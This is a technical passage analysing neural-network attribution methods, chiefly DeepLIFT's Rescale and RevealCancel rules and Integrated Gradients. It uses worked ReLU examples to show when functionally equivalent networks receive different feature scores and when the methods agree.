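Sundararajan and colleagues explain the result by saying that the chain rule does not hold in general for "discrete gradients", meaning ratios of finite differences. Write $u$ for the input of a system, $v$ for some intermediate value and $y$ for the output. In this notation, the formula in their paper is

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u} \neq \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta v} \cdot \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$$

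This is wrong if $u$, $v$ and $y$ are single numbers. The $\Delta v$ cancels, so the two sides are equal whenever $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are not zero. For example, suppose $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1)$, $y = v^2$, and $u$ goes from 0 to 3. Then $v$ goes from 0 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 4. The left side is 4/3, and the right side is 4/2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

$f$ and $g$ still prove the conclusion about DeepLIFT, but the explanation has to involve at least two features that differ from the reference. If only one feature differs, DeepLIFT gives every other feature a score of 0, so by completeness that feature's score equals the whole change in output. Equivalent networks then get the same scores.

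With two changing features, there is no single ratio to compute. DeepLIFT needs a multiplier for each feature, say $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the endpoints supply only one equation for the two of them. For $f$ and $g$ it is

$$3m_1 + m_2 = 1$$

The multipliers for $f$ are 1/2 and −1/2, and those for $g$ are 2/3 and −1. Both pairs satisfy the equation, as do infinitely many others.

Numerical analysts know this problem well. They use discrete gradients to simulate physical systems without letting the total energy drift, and they have a formal definition. Eidnes (2020), in *Order theory for discrete gradient methods*, defines a discrete gradient of a function $H$ as a vector $\overline{\nabla}H(x', x)$ that satisfies

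$$\overline{\nabla}H(x', x) \cdot (x - x') = H(x) - H(x')$$

and equals the ordinary gradient when the two points coincide. The equation is completeness in another notation. A function of one variable has a single discrete gradient, while functions of several variables have a wide variety, as *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) points out.

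One of these is the average gradient along the straight line between the two points, which Integrated Gradients uses. Another, the Itoh–Abe discrete gradient, moves from one point to the other by changing one variable at a time and assigns each variable the resulting change in $H$. For either $f$ or $g$, changing $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and then changing $x_2$ lowers it to 1, so the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and −1. Changing $x_2$ first leaves the output at 0, and then changing $x_1$ raises it to 1, so the contributions are 1 and 0.

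A method can be implementation invariant even when many answers are valid. The Itoh–Abe contributions depend on the order of the variables, but they are the same for $f$ and $g$ because they use only the outputs of the whole function. DeepLIFT can score $f$ and $g$ differently because it chooses multipliers one unit at a time and then combines them with its chain rule. This works for gradients, because a differentiable function has only one gradient at a point and every correct decomposition gives it. With finite differences, different decompositions can give different valid answers. Ancona and colleagues say that the chain rule fails in general for average gradients, which is more careful than the printed inequality.

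The failure requires two changing features, but they are not enough to cause it. If a network has one layer of nonlinearities followed by a linear output, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, leaving aside units exactly at a kink. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore get the same scores. $f$ and $g$ fall outside this case because, in each, one ReLU feeds another.

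Eidnes also describes an algorithm by Matsubara and colleagues that resembles DeepLIFT. It passes finite differences backwards through a neural network, using a discrete version of the chain rule, to simulate a physical system whose energy the network has learned. Any discrete gradient would conserve energy in the simulation, because the proof of conservation uses only the endpoint equation. But that equation does not determine the gradient's individual components, which matter for attribution.

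### A network that always outputs 0

Sundararajan and colleagues stop at the pair itself. Two stronger results follow from the same arithmetic, although their paper does not derive them.

First, run $f$ and $g$ side by side and subtract one output from the other. The combined network $N = f - g$ outputs 0 for every input, because $f$ and $g$ are equal everywhere. Its last step is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, so the linear rule subtracts the scores as well:

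$$C_{x_1} = 1.5 - 2 = -0.5, \qquad C_{x_2} = -0.5 - (-1) = 0.5$$

At the input (3, 1), the Rescale rule thus gives $x_1$ a score of −0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, although neither feature can affect the output. The scores satisfy completeness because they add up to 0, but they violate what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity(b), which requires a score of 0 for any feature the function does not depend on.

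Second, take any network $F$ that has $x_1$ and $x_2$ among its inputs, and add $c$ times $N$ to its output, where $c$ is any number. This adds 0 to every output, so the function stays the same. At the input (3, 1) with the reference (0, 0), however, the two scores shift by $-0.5c$ and $0.5c$. If $F$ is the network $f$, the results are:

| $c$ | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
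| −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

All five networks compute the same function. With $c = -1$ the scores are those of $g$, with $c = 3$ $x_2$ gets the entire score, and with $c = 5$ both scores have the opposite sign from those of $f$. Some value of $c$ produces any given pair of scores that adds up to 1. Every such pair passes a completeness check, because completeness fixes only the sum.

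The construction also works for other inputs and for networks with more features. Choose two features $i$ and $j$ that both differ from the reference, and put a linear layer in front of $N$ that computes

$$\frac{3(x_i - x'_i)}{\Delta x_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x_j - x'_j}{\Delta x_j}$$

where $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta x_j$ are the differences at the chosen input, held fixed as constants. At that input $N$ then receives (3, 1), and at the reference it receives (0, 0), so it again moves $0.5c$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$. By repeating this for other pairs, one can reach every set of scores for the changed features that has the right total.

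Someone has to build this worst case on purpose, so it doesn't show how much the scores of two ordinary trained networks are likely to differ.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a similar construction for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the image classifier VGG19, in a setting where some regions of the input have no influence on the output being explained. It then adds neurons that receive signals from those regions. Their effects cancel in the next layer, so the model still computes the same function. But a version of LRP called the $z^+$ rule now assigns nearly all of the attribution to the regions without influence.

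The Rescale rule gives the network $f - g$ nonzero scores because its two halves compute the same value in different ways. If two identical units had opposite outgoing weights, the rule would give them equal and opposite contributions, which would cancel.

### Rewrites that leave the scores unchanged

Engineers often rewrite a network without changing its function, for instance to make it run faster. Many of these changes have no effect on Rescale scores:

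- Merging two consecutive linear layers into one, or splitting one into two. The weights of the merged layer are the same sums of products that the chain rule for multipliers computes, and the biases cancel.
- Folding batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer at inference. Batch normalisation standardises the values of each unit, but once training is over it uses a fixed mean and a fixed scale, so it is just another linear step with a constant.
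- Reordering the units in a layer. The routes from input to output are the same, and only the order of the terms in the sum changes.
- Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. The differences in the ReLU's input and output both grow by the factor $c$, so its multiplier stays the same, and the factors $c$ and $1/c$ on the weights cancel.
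- Merging or splitting a chain of one-input functions. The intermediate difference cancels, as in the example with $u$, $v$ and $y$. A sigmoid, for instance, gets the same multiplier if someone rewrites it as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(z/2)$.

The entry on batch normalisation does not hold for every propagation method. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which LRP violated implementation invariance on batch normalisation layers. The Rescale rule avoids this problem because it works with differences, in which a constant shift cancels out.

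These results hold in exact arithmetic. In software, a very small $c$ in the fourth rewrite can shrink a ReLU's difference-from-reference below the threshold where the program uses the gradient instead of the ratio. If the ReLU's input crosses zero between the two runs, the gradient and the ratio differ, so the score changes.

Regrouping a product can also change the scores. You et al. show this for an LRP rule that splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. In their example, $x_1 x_2 x_3$ has the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A network that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which share the other 12. A network that computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ instead gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$. A DeepLIFT rule that split products equally would give the same scores with an all-zero reference.

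This kind of regrouping occurs in practice. Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in transformers, multiplies three matrices, and a programmer can start with either neighbouring pair. You et al. tried both orders in a small model for handwritten digits and found that the two sets of LRP scores were not fully correlated.

### How much freedom does a fixed architecture leave?

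*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) proves that reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons in any hidden layer of a fully connected ReLU network leave the network's function unchanged.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studies whether any other changes to the parameters, called hidden symmetries, leave the function unchanged. It proves that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, the parameter settings without hidden symmetries fill a region of positive volume.

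If a network has no hidden symmetries, every equivalent network with the same architecture differs from it only by reordering and rescaling neurons. Neither changes DeepLIFT's Rescale scores, so all of these networks get identical attributions. Changing the architecture, for example by adding a multiple of $f - g$, can still change the scores.

The networks $f$ and $g$, however, differ by a hidden symmetry. Grigsby and colleagues list several ways such a symmetry can arise, including when a later ReLU erases a distinction made by earlier layers. Here, the output ReLU erases the difference between $f$ and $g$ when $x_1 < 1$.

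Hidden symmetries also arise when two units in consecutive layers are never active at the same time. The weight between them then has no effect on the function. It can still affect the Rescale scores, as a small extension of $f$ shows. Add a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$, and subtract it at the output unit with some weight $v \geq 0$:

$$f_v(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)\big)$$

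The new unit is positive only when $x_1 < 1$, where the output is already 0 and subtracting more keeps it at 0. So $f_v$ computes the same function as $f$ for every $v \geq 0$.

Now compare (3, 1) with (0, 0) again. The new unit falls from 1 to 0, which adds $v$ to the amount that $x_1$ contributes to the output unit's input. That contribution is now $3 + v$, while $x_2$ still contributes −1. The output unit's input rises by $2 + v$ in total, from $-1 - v$ to 1, and its output rises by 1, so the multiplier is $1/(2 + v)$. The scores are

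$$C_{x_1} = \frac{3 + v}{2 + v}, \qquad C_{x_2} = \frac{-1}{2 + v}$$

With $v = 0$, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.5 and −0.5, as before. With $v = 8$, they are 1.1 and −0.1. As $v$ grows, the score for $x_2$ approaches 0.

Training on prediction error does not favour any value of $v$, because the derivative of the output with respect to $v$ is 0 at every input. As long as the other parameters keep these values, gradient descent leaves $v$ at its random initial value, unless a separate penalty on large weights shrinks it. This network is an example of the problem Sundararajan and colleagues worried about, in which attributions depend on the starting point of training.

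Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common hidden symmetries are in randomly initialised networks by measuring the functional dimension, the number of independent ways the function can change when the parameters change slightly. Their results suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs grow together. Deep, narrow networks are therefore the most likely to have hidden symmetries, which could lead to different scores for the same function.

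These estimates are for untrained networks and do not measure attributions. Some hidden symmetries do not affect the scores. For example, if a unit outputs 0 for every input, small changes to its incoming weights leave it inactive. Its multiplier stays 0, so the Rescale scores do not change.

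## Does treating positive and negative contributions separately help?

The Rescale rule gives each nonlinearity one multiplier and applies it to every input, whether that input's contribution is positive or negative. If the contributions cancel, the scores can hide a feature that the output depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, for such cases. It fixes their example and did well in their 2017 experiments, but it does not make DeepLIFT implementation invariant. Some ways of rewriting the network change RevealCancel scores without changing Rescale scores.

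### The smaller input takes all the credit

Their example is a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 3), the output rises from 0 to 3. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Feature $x_1$ contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and $x_2$ contributes the whole 3. At (3, 5) the ReLU's output stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and $x_1$ contributes the whole 3, which means Rescale again attributes the entire change in output to the smaller input.

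This is misleading because returning either feature to 0 also returns the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer, because $x_1$ is always the larger input on the straight path from (0, 0) to (5, 3), so the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 0 all along it.

Positive and negative contributions often cancel inside networks. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that on average 49% of the neurons in the fully connected networks they analysed were involved in conflicts that gradient-based attribution methods neglect.

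### Two groups at each nonlinearity

RevealCancel sorts the inputs of a nonlinearity by the direction in which they push it. Let $h = f(z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum with reference value $z^0$. The positive and negative parts of its change are

$$\Delta z^+ = \sum_{i:\, w_i \Delta x_i > 0} w_i \Delta x_i, \qquad \Delta z^- = \sum_{i:\, w_i \Delta x_i < 0} w_i \Delta x_i$$

The rule divides the change in $h$ between the two parts:

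$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big]$$

Each group gets its own multiplier, $\Delta h^+ / \Delta z^+$ or $\Delta h^- / \Delta z^-$, and the inputs in a group share its credit in proportion to their contributions to $z$. Since $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ add up to $f(z) - f(z^0)$, the rule is complete at each unit. The chain rule for multipliers then passes the total back to the features.

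The formulas come from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a payoff among players by averaging each player's marginal effect over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the two groups, so there are only two orders. The positive group either joins first, moving the output from $f(z^0)$ to $f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)$, or second, moving it from $f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)$ to $f(z)$. $\Delta h^+$ is the average of these two effects.

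*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) places both DeepLIFT rules in one family. A rule in this family splits a unit's inputs into $K$ groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value linearly among its members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups are possible, but the computation grows exponentially with $K$.

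If all the inputs' contributions have the same sign, one of RevealCancel's groups is empty and the rule reduces to Rescale. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both rules assign 2.25 to $x_1$ and 0.75 to $x_2$, while the exact Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5.

The rules also divide interactions differently, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains. Suppose $f(z) = z^3$ and $z$ moves from 0 to $p + n$, where $p$ is the positive part and $n$ the negative part. The output contains the term $3p^2n$, which depends on both parts. Rescale splits this term in proportion to the exponents, so $p$ gets two thirds of it, while RevealCancel gives each part half.

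### Half the minimum for each input

For the minimum network with two positive inputs and a reference of zeros, $\Delta z^+ = x_1$ and $\Delta z^- = -x_2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) = x_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = 0$, the formulas give

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(x_1, x_2)$$

$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_1\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\min(x_1, x_2)$$

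Both lines use the definition of the network, $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The last step subtracts $h$ from $x_1$, so the scores are

$$C_{x_1} = x_1 - \Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(x_1, x_2), \qquad C_{x_2} = -\Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(x_1, x_2)$$

At (5, 3), each feature gets 1.5.

At (3, 5), the ReLU outputs 0 in both runs, so $\Delta h = 0$, but $\Delta h^+ = 1.5$ and $\Delta h^- = -1.5$. A backward pass that skipped unchanged units would lose both parts and give the Rescale answer of 3 and 0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a special case to the linear rule. When a unit's total change is 0, its positive and negative parts still pass through the next weight, and each is split equally between the positive and negative sides of the next unit.

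### Does the rule restore implementation invariance?

The 2017 paper does not take up this question. The calculations that follow are worked from its formulas and do not appear in it.

The standard test is the pair of networks $f$ and $g$ from the previous section, at (3, 1), and RevealCancel passes it. In $f$, the output ReLU starts at −1 and receives contributions of 3 and −1:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = -0.5$$

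In $g$, it starts at 0 and receives 2 and −1:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = -0.5$$

Both networks get 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The scores match because the positive group at the output unit consists entirely of $x_1$'s effect, and the negative group entirely of $x_2$'s. Switching a group on or off is then the same as switching a feature on or off, so the four values in the formulas are the network's own outputs at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Equivalent networks have the same outputs at these points. For the same reason, RevealCancel gives the network $f_v$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for every $v$, whereas its Rescale scores depended on $v$, a weight with no effect on the function.

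With three features, two of them have to share a group, and the agreement can break down. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

at (3, −1, 1), with zeros as the reference. The output rises from 0 to 1. The contributions to the ReLU are 3, −1 and −1, so $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -2$:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 2, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 3) = -1$$

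Feature $x_1$ gets 2, and the other two split −1 equally.

Now let a linear unit compute $u = x_1 - x_3$ first, and feed $u + x_2$ to the ReLU. The function is the same. But $u = 2$, so the ReLU now receives contributions of 2 and −1:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = -0.5$$

The multiplier for $u$ is 1.5/2 = 0.75. So $x_1$ gets 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and $x_3$ gets −1 × 0.75 = −0.75, while $x_2$ keeps −0.5.

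An even smaller change removes the effect of RevealCancel entirely. Suppose one linear unit computes the whole sum, $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 1$, and a second linear unit copies the result and passes it to the ReLU. The linear rule sorts an input by the sign of its total contribution, so the copy has a positive part of 1 and a negative part of 0. The ReLU therefore receives no negative part, and RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale. An implementation could pass the two parts through a copying unit unchanged, but the published linear rule does not.

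| How the network computes the sum | RevealCancel scores | Rescale scores |
|---|---|---|
| All three features at once | 2, −0.5, −0.5 | 3, −1, −1 |
| $x_1 - x_3$ first, then $x_2$ | 2.25, −0.5, −0.75 | 3, −1, −1 |
| All three at once, then a copy | 3, −1, −1 | 3, −1, −1 |

The scores in every row add up to 1 under both rules. Rescale gives the same scores in all three rows because splitting or merging linear layers never affects it. RevealCancel's scores can change when layers are split or merged, because an intermediate sum changes which features share a group.

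The scores in the top row for RevealCancel are the exact Shapley values of the three features. The features can be switched on in six orders. Feature $x_1$ adds 3 in the two orders where it comes first, 2 in the two where it comes second, and 1 in the two where it comes last, which averages to 2. The other two features contribute equally to the sum, so each gets half of the remaining −1. In this example, RevealCancel is therefore closer to the Shapley values than Rescale in one version of the network, but it loses part or all of that advantage in the others.

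Using more groups at each unit would not help. In the network with $u$, the ReLU has only two inputs, and RevealCancel already puts them in separate groups. The unequal split between $x_1$ and $x_3$ arises when the credit for $u$ passes back through the linear unit.

### How much credit should a cancelled feature get?

Dejl and colleagues argue that RevealCancel still underestimates the effects of cancelling features. They illustrate feature conflicts with a unit from an imaginary heart-attack predictor, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$. Chest pain ($x_1 = 1$) raises the risk, and pain that worsens with breathing ($x_2 = 1$) cancels it, so the output is 0. Gradients and Rescale give both features a score of 0. The RevealCancel formulas give 0.45 and −0.45. But without $x_2$ the output would be 0.9, so Dejl and colleagues put the conflict's magnitude at 0.9, twice the size of either score.

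Their own method, CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), gives every feature a positive and a negative score and lets the user set how much cancelled effects count. They prove that, at its most sensitive setting, CAFE does not understate conflicts within single neurons of a fully connected ReLU network when the reference is zero. For the heart-attack unit, though, 0.45 and −0.45 are the exact Shapley values. They are too small only if a score should measure the largest effect a feature could have had, rather than its effect averaged over the orders in which features can be added.

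Sometimes a cancelled effect should get no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that fires only when its input has risen past a threshold. If smaller changes are just noise, they should score 0, as they do under Rescale when the unit stays off. RevealCancel also considers the positive part without the negative part, and if the positive part alone would cross the threshold, the rule gives nonzero scores to both. Considering the positive part separately helps in the minimum example, but here it can give credit to noise.

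### Erasing pixels to change a digit

Shrikumar and colleagues first compared the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and a softmax. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly.

The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for instance an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, the researchers subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) with positive differences, starting with the largest. They measured success by how far the log-odds moved from the original class towards the target class, using 1,000 images of the original digit.

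On MNIST, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at every layer moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale at various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients, with either 5 or 10 integration steps, did about as well as gradient-times-input. Shrikumar and colleagues took this to mean that saturation and threshold jumps are uncommon on MNIST, so RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from something else.

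The test rewards scores that pick a good set of pixels to erase together. The result depends only on which pixels rank highest, so scores can do well without dividing credit correctly.

### Finding two motifs in simulated DNA

In the other experiment, the output depended on two patterns at once. GATA1 and TAL1 are proteins that regulate genes, and each binds preferentially to certain short DNA patterns, called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif at random positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither.

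The researchers trained one network, with two convolutional layers, global average pooling and one fully connected layer, on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, whether it contained the TAL1 motif, and whether it contained both. For every test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores within each match. A good method should give each motif's matches high scores on that motif's own task, with stronger matches scoring higher, and low scores on the other motif's task. On the task that requires both, it should credit both motifs, and more so when they occur together.

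That last task resembles the minimum function because it requires both motifs. On this task, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale at every layer sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer removed these misses.

RevealCancel at every layer worked best on MNIST, but here the scores were less noisy with Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so when one does not fire, its input may be noise that should get no credit.

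A later study with two of the same researchers found a much smaller benefit. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) built simulations from real measurements of accessible DNA in five cell types, keeping motifs where they occur in the genome. They fine-tuned two networks for each cell type and checked how well the scores separated motif positions from the rest of the sequence. Rescale at every layer performed about as well as the mixed setting, which was slightly ahead on the weaker of the two network designs. The researchers note that the choice of reference mattered more. Averaging over several shuffled sequences consistently beat a single reference of zeros or of background letter frequencies.

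### Choosing a rule for each layer

The original software defaults to the mixed setting for genomics, but it used RevealCancel at every layer for the MNIST results. The mixed setting is based on a guess about what the layers do: that convolutional units detect motifs and produce noise when they don't fire. However, the software applies the setting by layer type.

A fully connected layer computes the same thing as a convolutional layer whose filters cover the entire input. Suppose the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ has a fully connected layer with weights 1, 1 and −1. Under the genomics default, its scores at (3, −1, 1) are 2, −0.5 and −0.5. If a programmer writes the layer as a convolution with one filter of length three and the same weights, the default switches to Rescale and the scores become 3, −1 and −1, although the values of the units and the output are unchanged. Choosing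 a rule for each layer thus makes the scores depend on the architecture in one more way, even when either rule alone would give both networks the same scores.

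## When do DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree?

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. The two methods give identical scores for any network with a single layer of nonlinearities and for some deeper networks. In experiments, they performed almost the same on small image classifiers and on a model that predicts height from genetic variants, but they differed considerably on large models of DNA.

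### One layer of nonlinearities

Take a network whose hidden units each apply a one-input function $\varphi_j$ to a weighted sum, and whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

$$F(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\varphi_j(z_j), \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$$

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the weighted sum in unit $j$ is

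$$z_j(\alpha) = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}(x'_i + \alpha\,\Delta x_i) = z_j^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z_j$$

so it moves at a constant speed from its reference value to its actual value. Putting the gradient of $F$ into the formula for Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta x_i \sum_j v_j w_{ji} \int_0^1 \varphi_j'(z_j^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z_j)\,d\alpha$$

Now substitute $u = z_j^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z_j$. With $h_j = \varphi_j(z_j)$, the integral becomes

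$$\frac{1}{\Delta z_j}\int_{z_j^0}^{z_j} \varphi_j'(u)\,du = \frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}$$

which is the Rescale multiplier. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}\,v_j$$

and this is DeepLIFT's score for feature $i$. If $\Delta z_j = 0$, the integral is simply the slope at $z_j^0$, and DeepLIFT also uses the slope in that case.

The result holds for any biases, any reference and any mixture of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. It also allows direct links from the inputs to the output, so it covers the minimum network, $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. This is why both methods give all the credit to the smaller input in that network, which shows that they can agree without dividing the credit sensibly.

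For these networks, DeepLIFT computes the integral exactly in one backward pass, and the usual numerical version of Integrated Gradients only approximates it.

A sigmoid or softmax after the hidden layer counts as a second layer of nonlinearities, so DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients may give different scores for the probability even though they give the same scores for the logit.

### When deeper networks agree

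In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every unit's value by $\alpha$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ at each layer. With a reference of zeros, the points on the straight path from the reference to the input $x$ are $\alpha x$, so no ReLU switches on or off after the start. The gradient is therefore the same at every point after the start, so Integrated Gradients reduces to gradient-times-input. DeepLIFT also reduces to gradient-times-input, as an earlier section showed, so the two methods agree however deep the network is.

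A more general condition covers both this case and the single hidden layer. The methods agree if, on every route from an input to the output, at most one nonlinearity changes its slope along the straight path. If a unit's slope changes, every nonlinearity that feeds it must have a constant slope, because it shares a route with the unit. The unit's input therefore changes at a constant rate, and its Rescale multiplier equals its average slope along the path. The other slopes on the route are constant, so they can be taken outside the average, and the product of the averages equals the average of the product.

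### Why the scores for g differ

The networks $f$ and $g$ from the earlier section on equivalent networks compute the same function, but DeepLIFT gives them different scores:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the features are $x_1 = 3\alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. In $f$, both hidden ReLUs stay on, and the output ReLU receives

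$$3\alpha - 1 - \alpha = 2\alpha - 1$$

It is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. While it is on, the slopes are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so their averages over the whole path are ½ and −½. Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_{x_1} = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{x_2} = 1 \times \big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big) = -0.5$$

Only one ReLU on each route switches, so the condition holds and DeepLIFT gives the same scores.

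In $g$, the ReLU fed by $x_1$ also switches:

| Part of the path | ReLU fed by $x_1$ | Input to the output ReLU | Gradient of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3 | off | falls from 0 to −1/3 | 0 and 0 |
| $\alpha$ from 1/3 to 1/2 | on | rises from −1/3 to 0 | 0 and 0 |
| $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1 | on | rises from 0 to 1 | 1 and −1 |

The gradient is again 0 for half of the path and (1, −1) for the other half, so Integrated Gradients still gives 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the path. The output ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1 between them, so DeepLIFT gives that unit a multiplier of 1, although the unit is off for half of the path. As a result, $x_2$ gets −1 instead of −0.5. The multiplier for $x_1$ is ⅔ × 1 instead of ½, so $x_1$ gets 2 instead of 1.5.

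The Rescale multiplier is still an average of the unit's slope, but a weighted one. If $z(\alpha)$ is the unit's input along the path, then

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{\int_0^1 \varphi'(z(\alpha))\,z'(\alpha)\,d\alpha}{\int_0^1 z'(\alpha)\,d\alpha}$$

The weights are the speeds $z'(\alpha)$. In the first hidden layer the speed is constant, so the weights have no effect. At the output unit of $g$, the speed is −1 for the first third of the path and 2 for the rest. The numerator is 2 × ½ = 1 and the denominator is −⅓ + 4/3 = 1.

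Replacing the weighted average with a plain one would make DeepLIFT incomplete. The output ReLU is on for half the path, so the multipliers would be ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ for $x_1$ and −½ for $x_2$. The scores would be 1 and −0.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

Whether the methods agree also depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), no ReLU switches in either network on the way to (3, 1), and both methods give both networks scores of 2 and −1.

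### Removing several features at once

Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods on trained networks with a property they call Sensitivity-n, which extends completeness to subsets of the features. A method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{[S=0]})$$

where $x_{[S=0]}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. If $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zeros. If $n$ is 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone.

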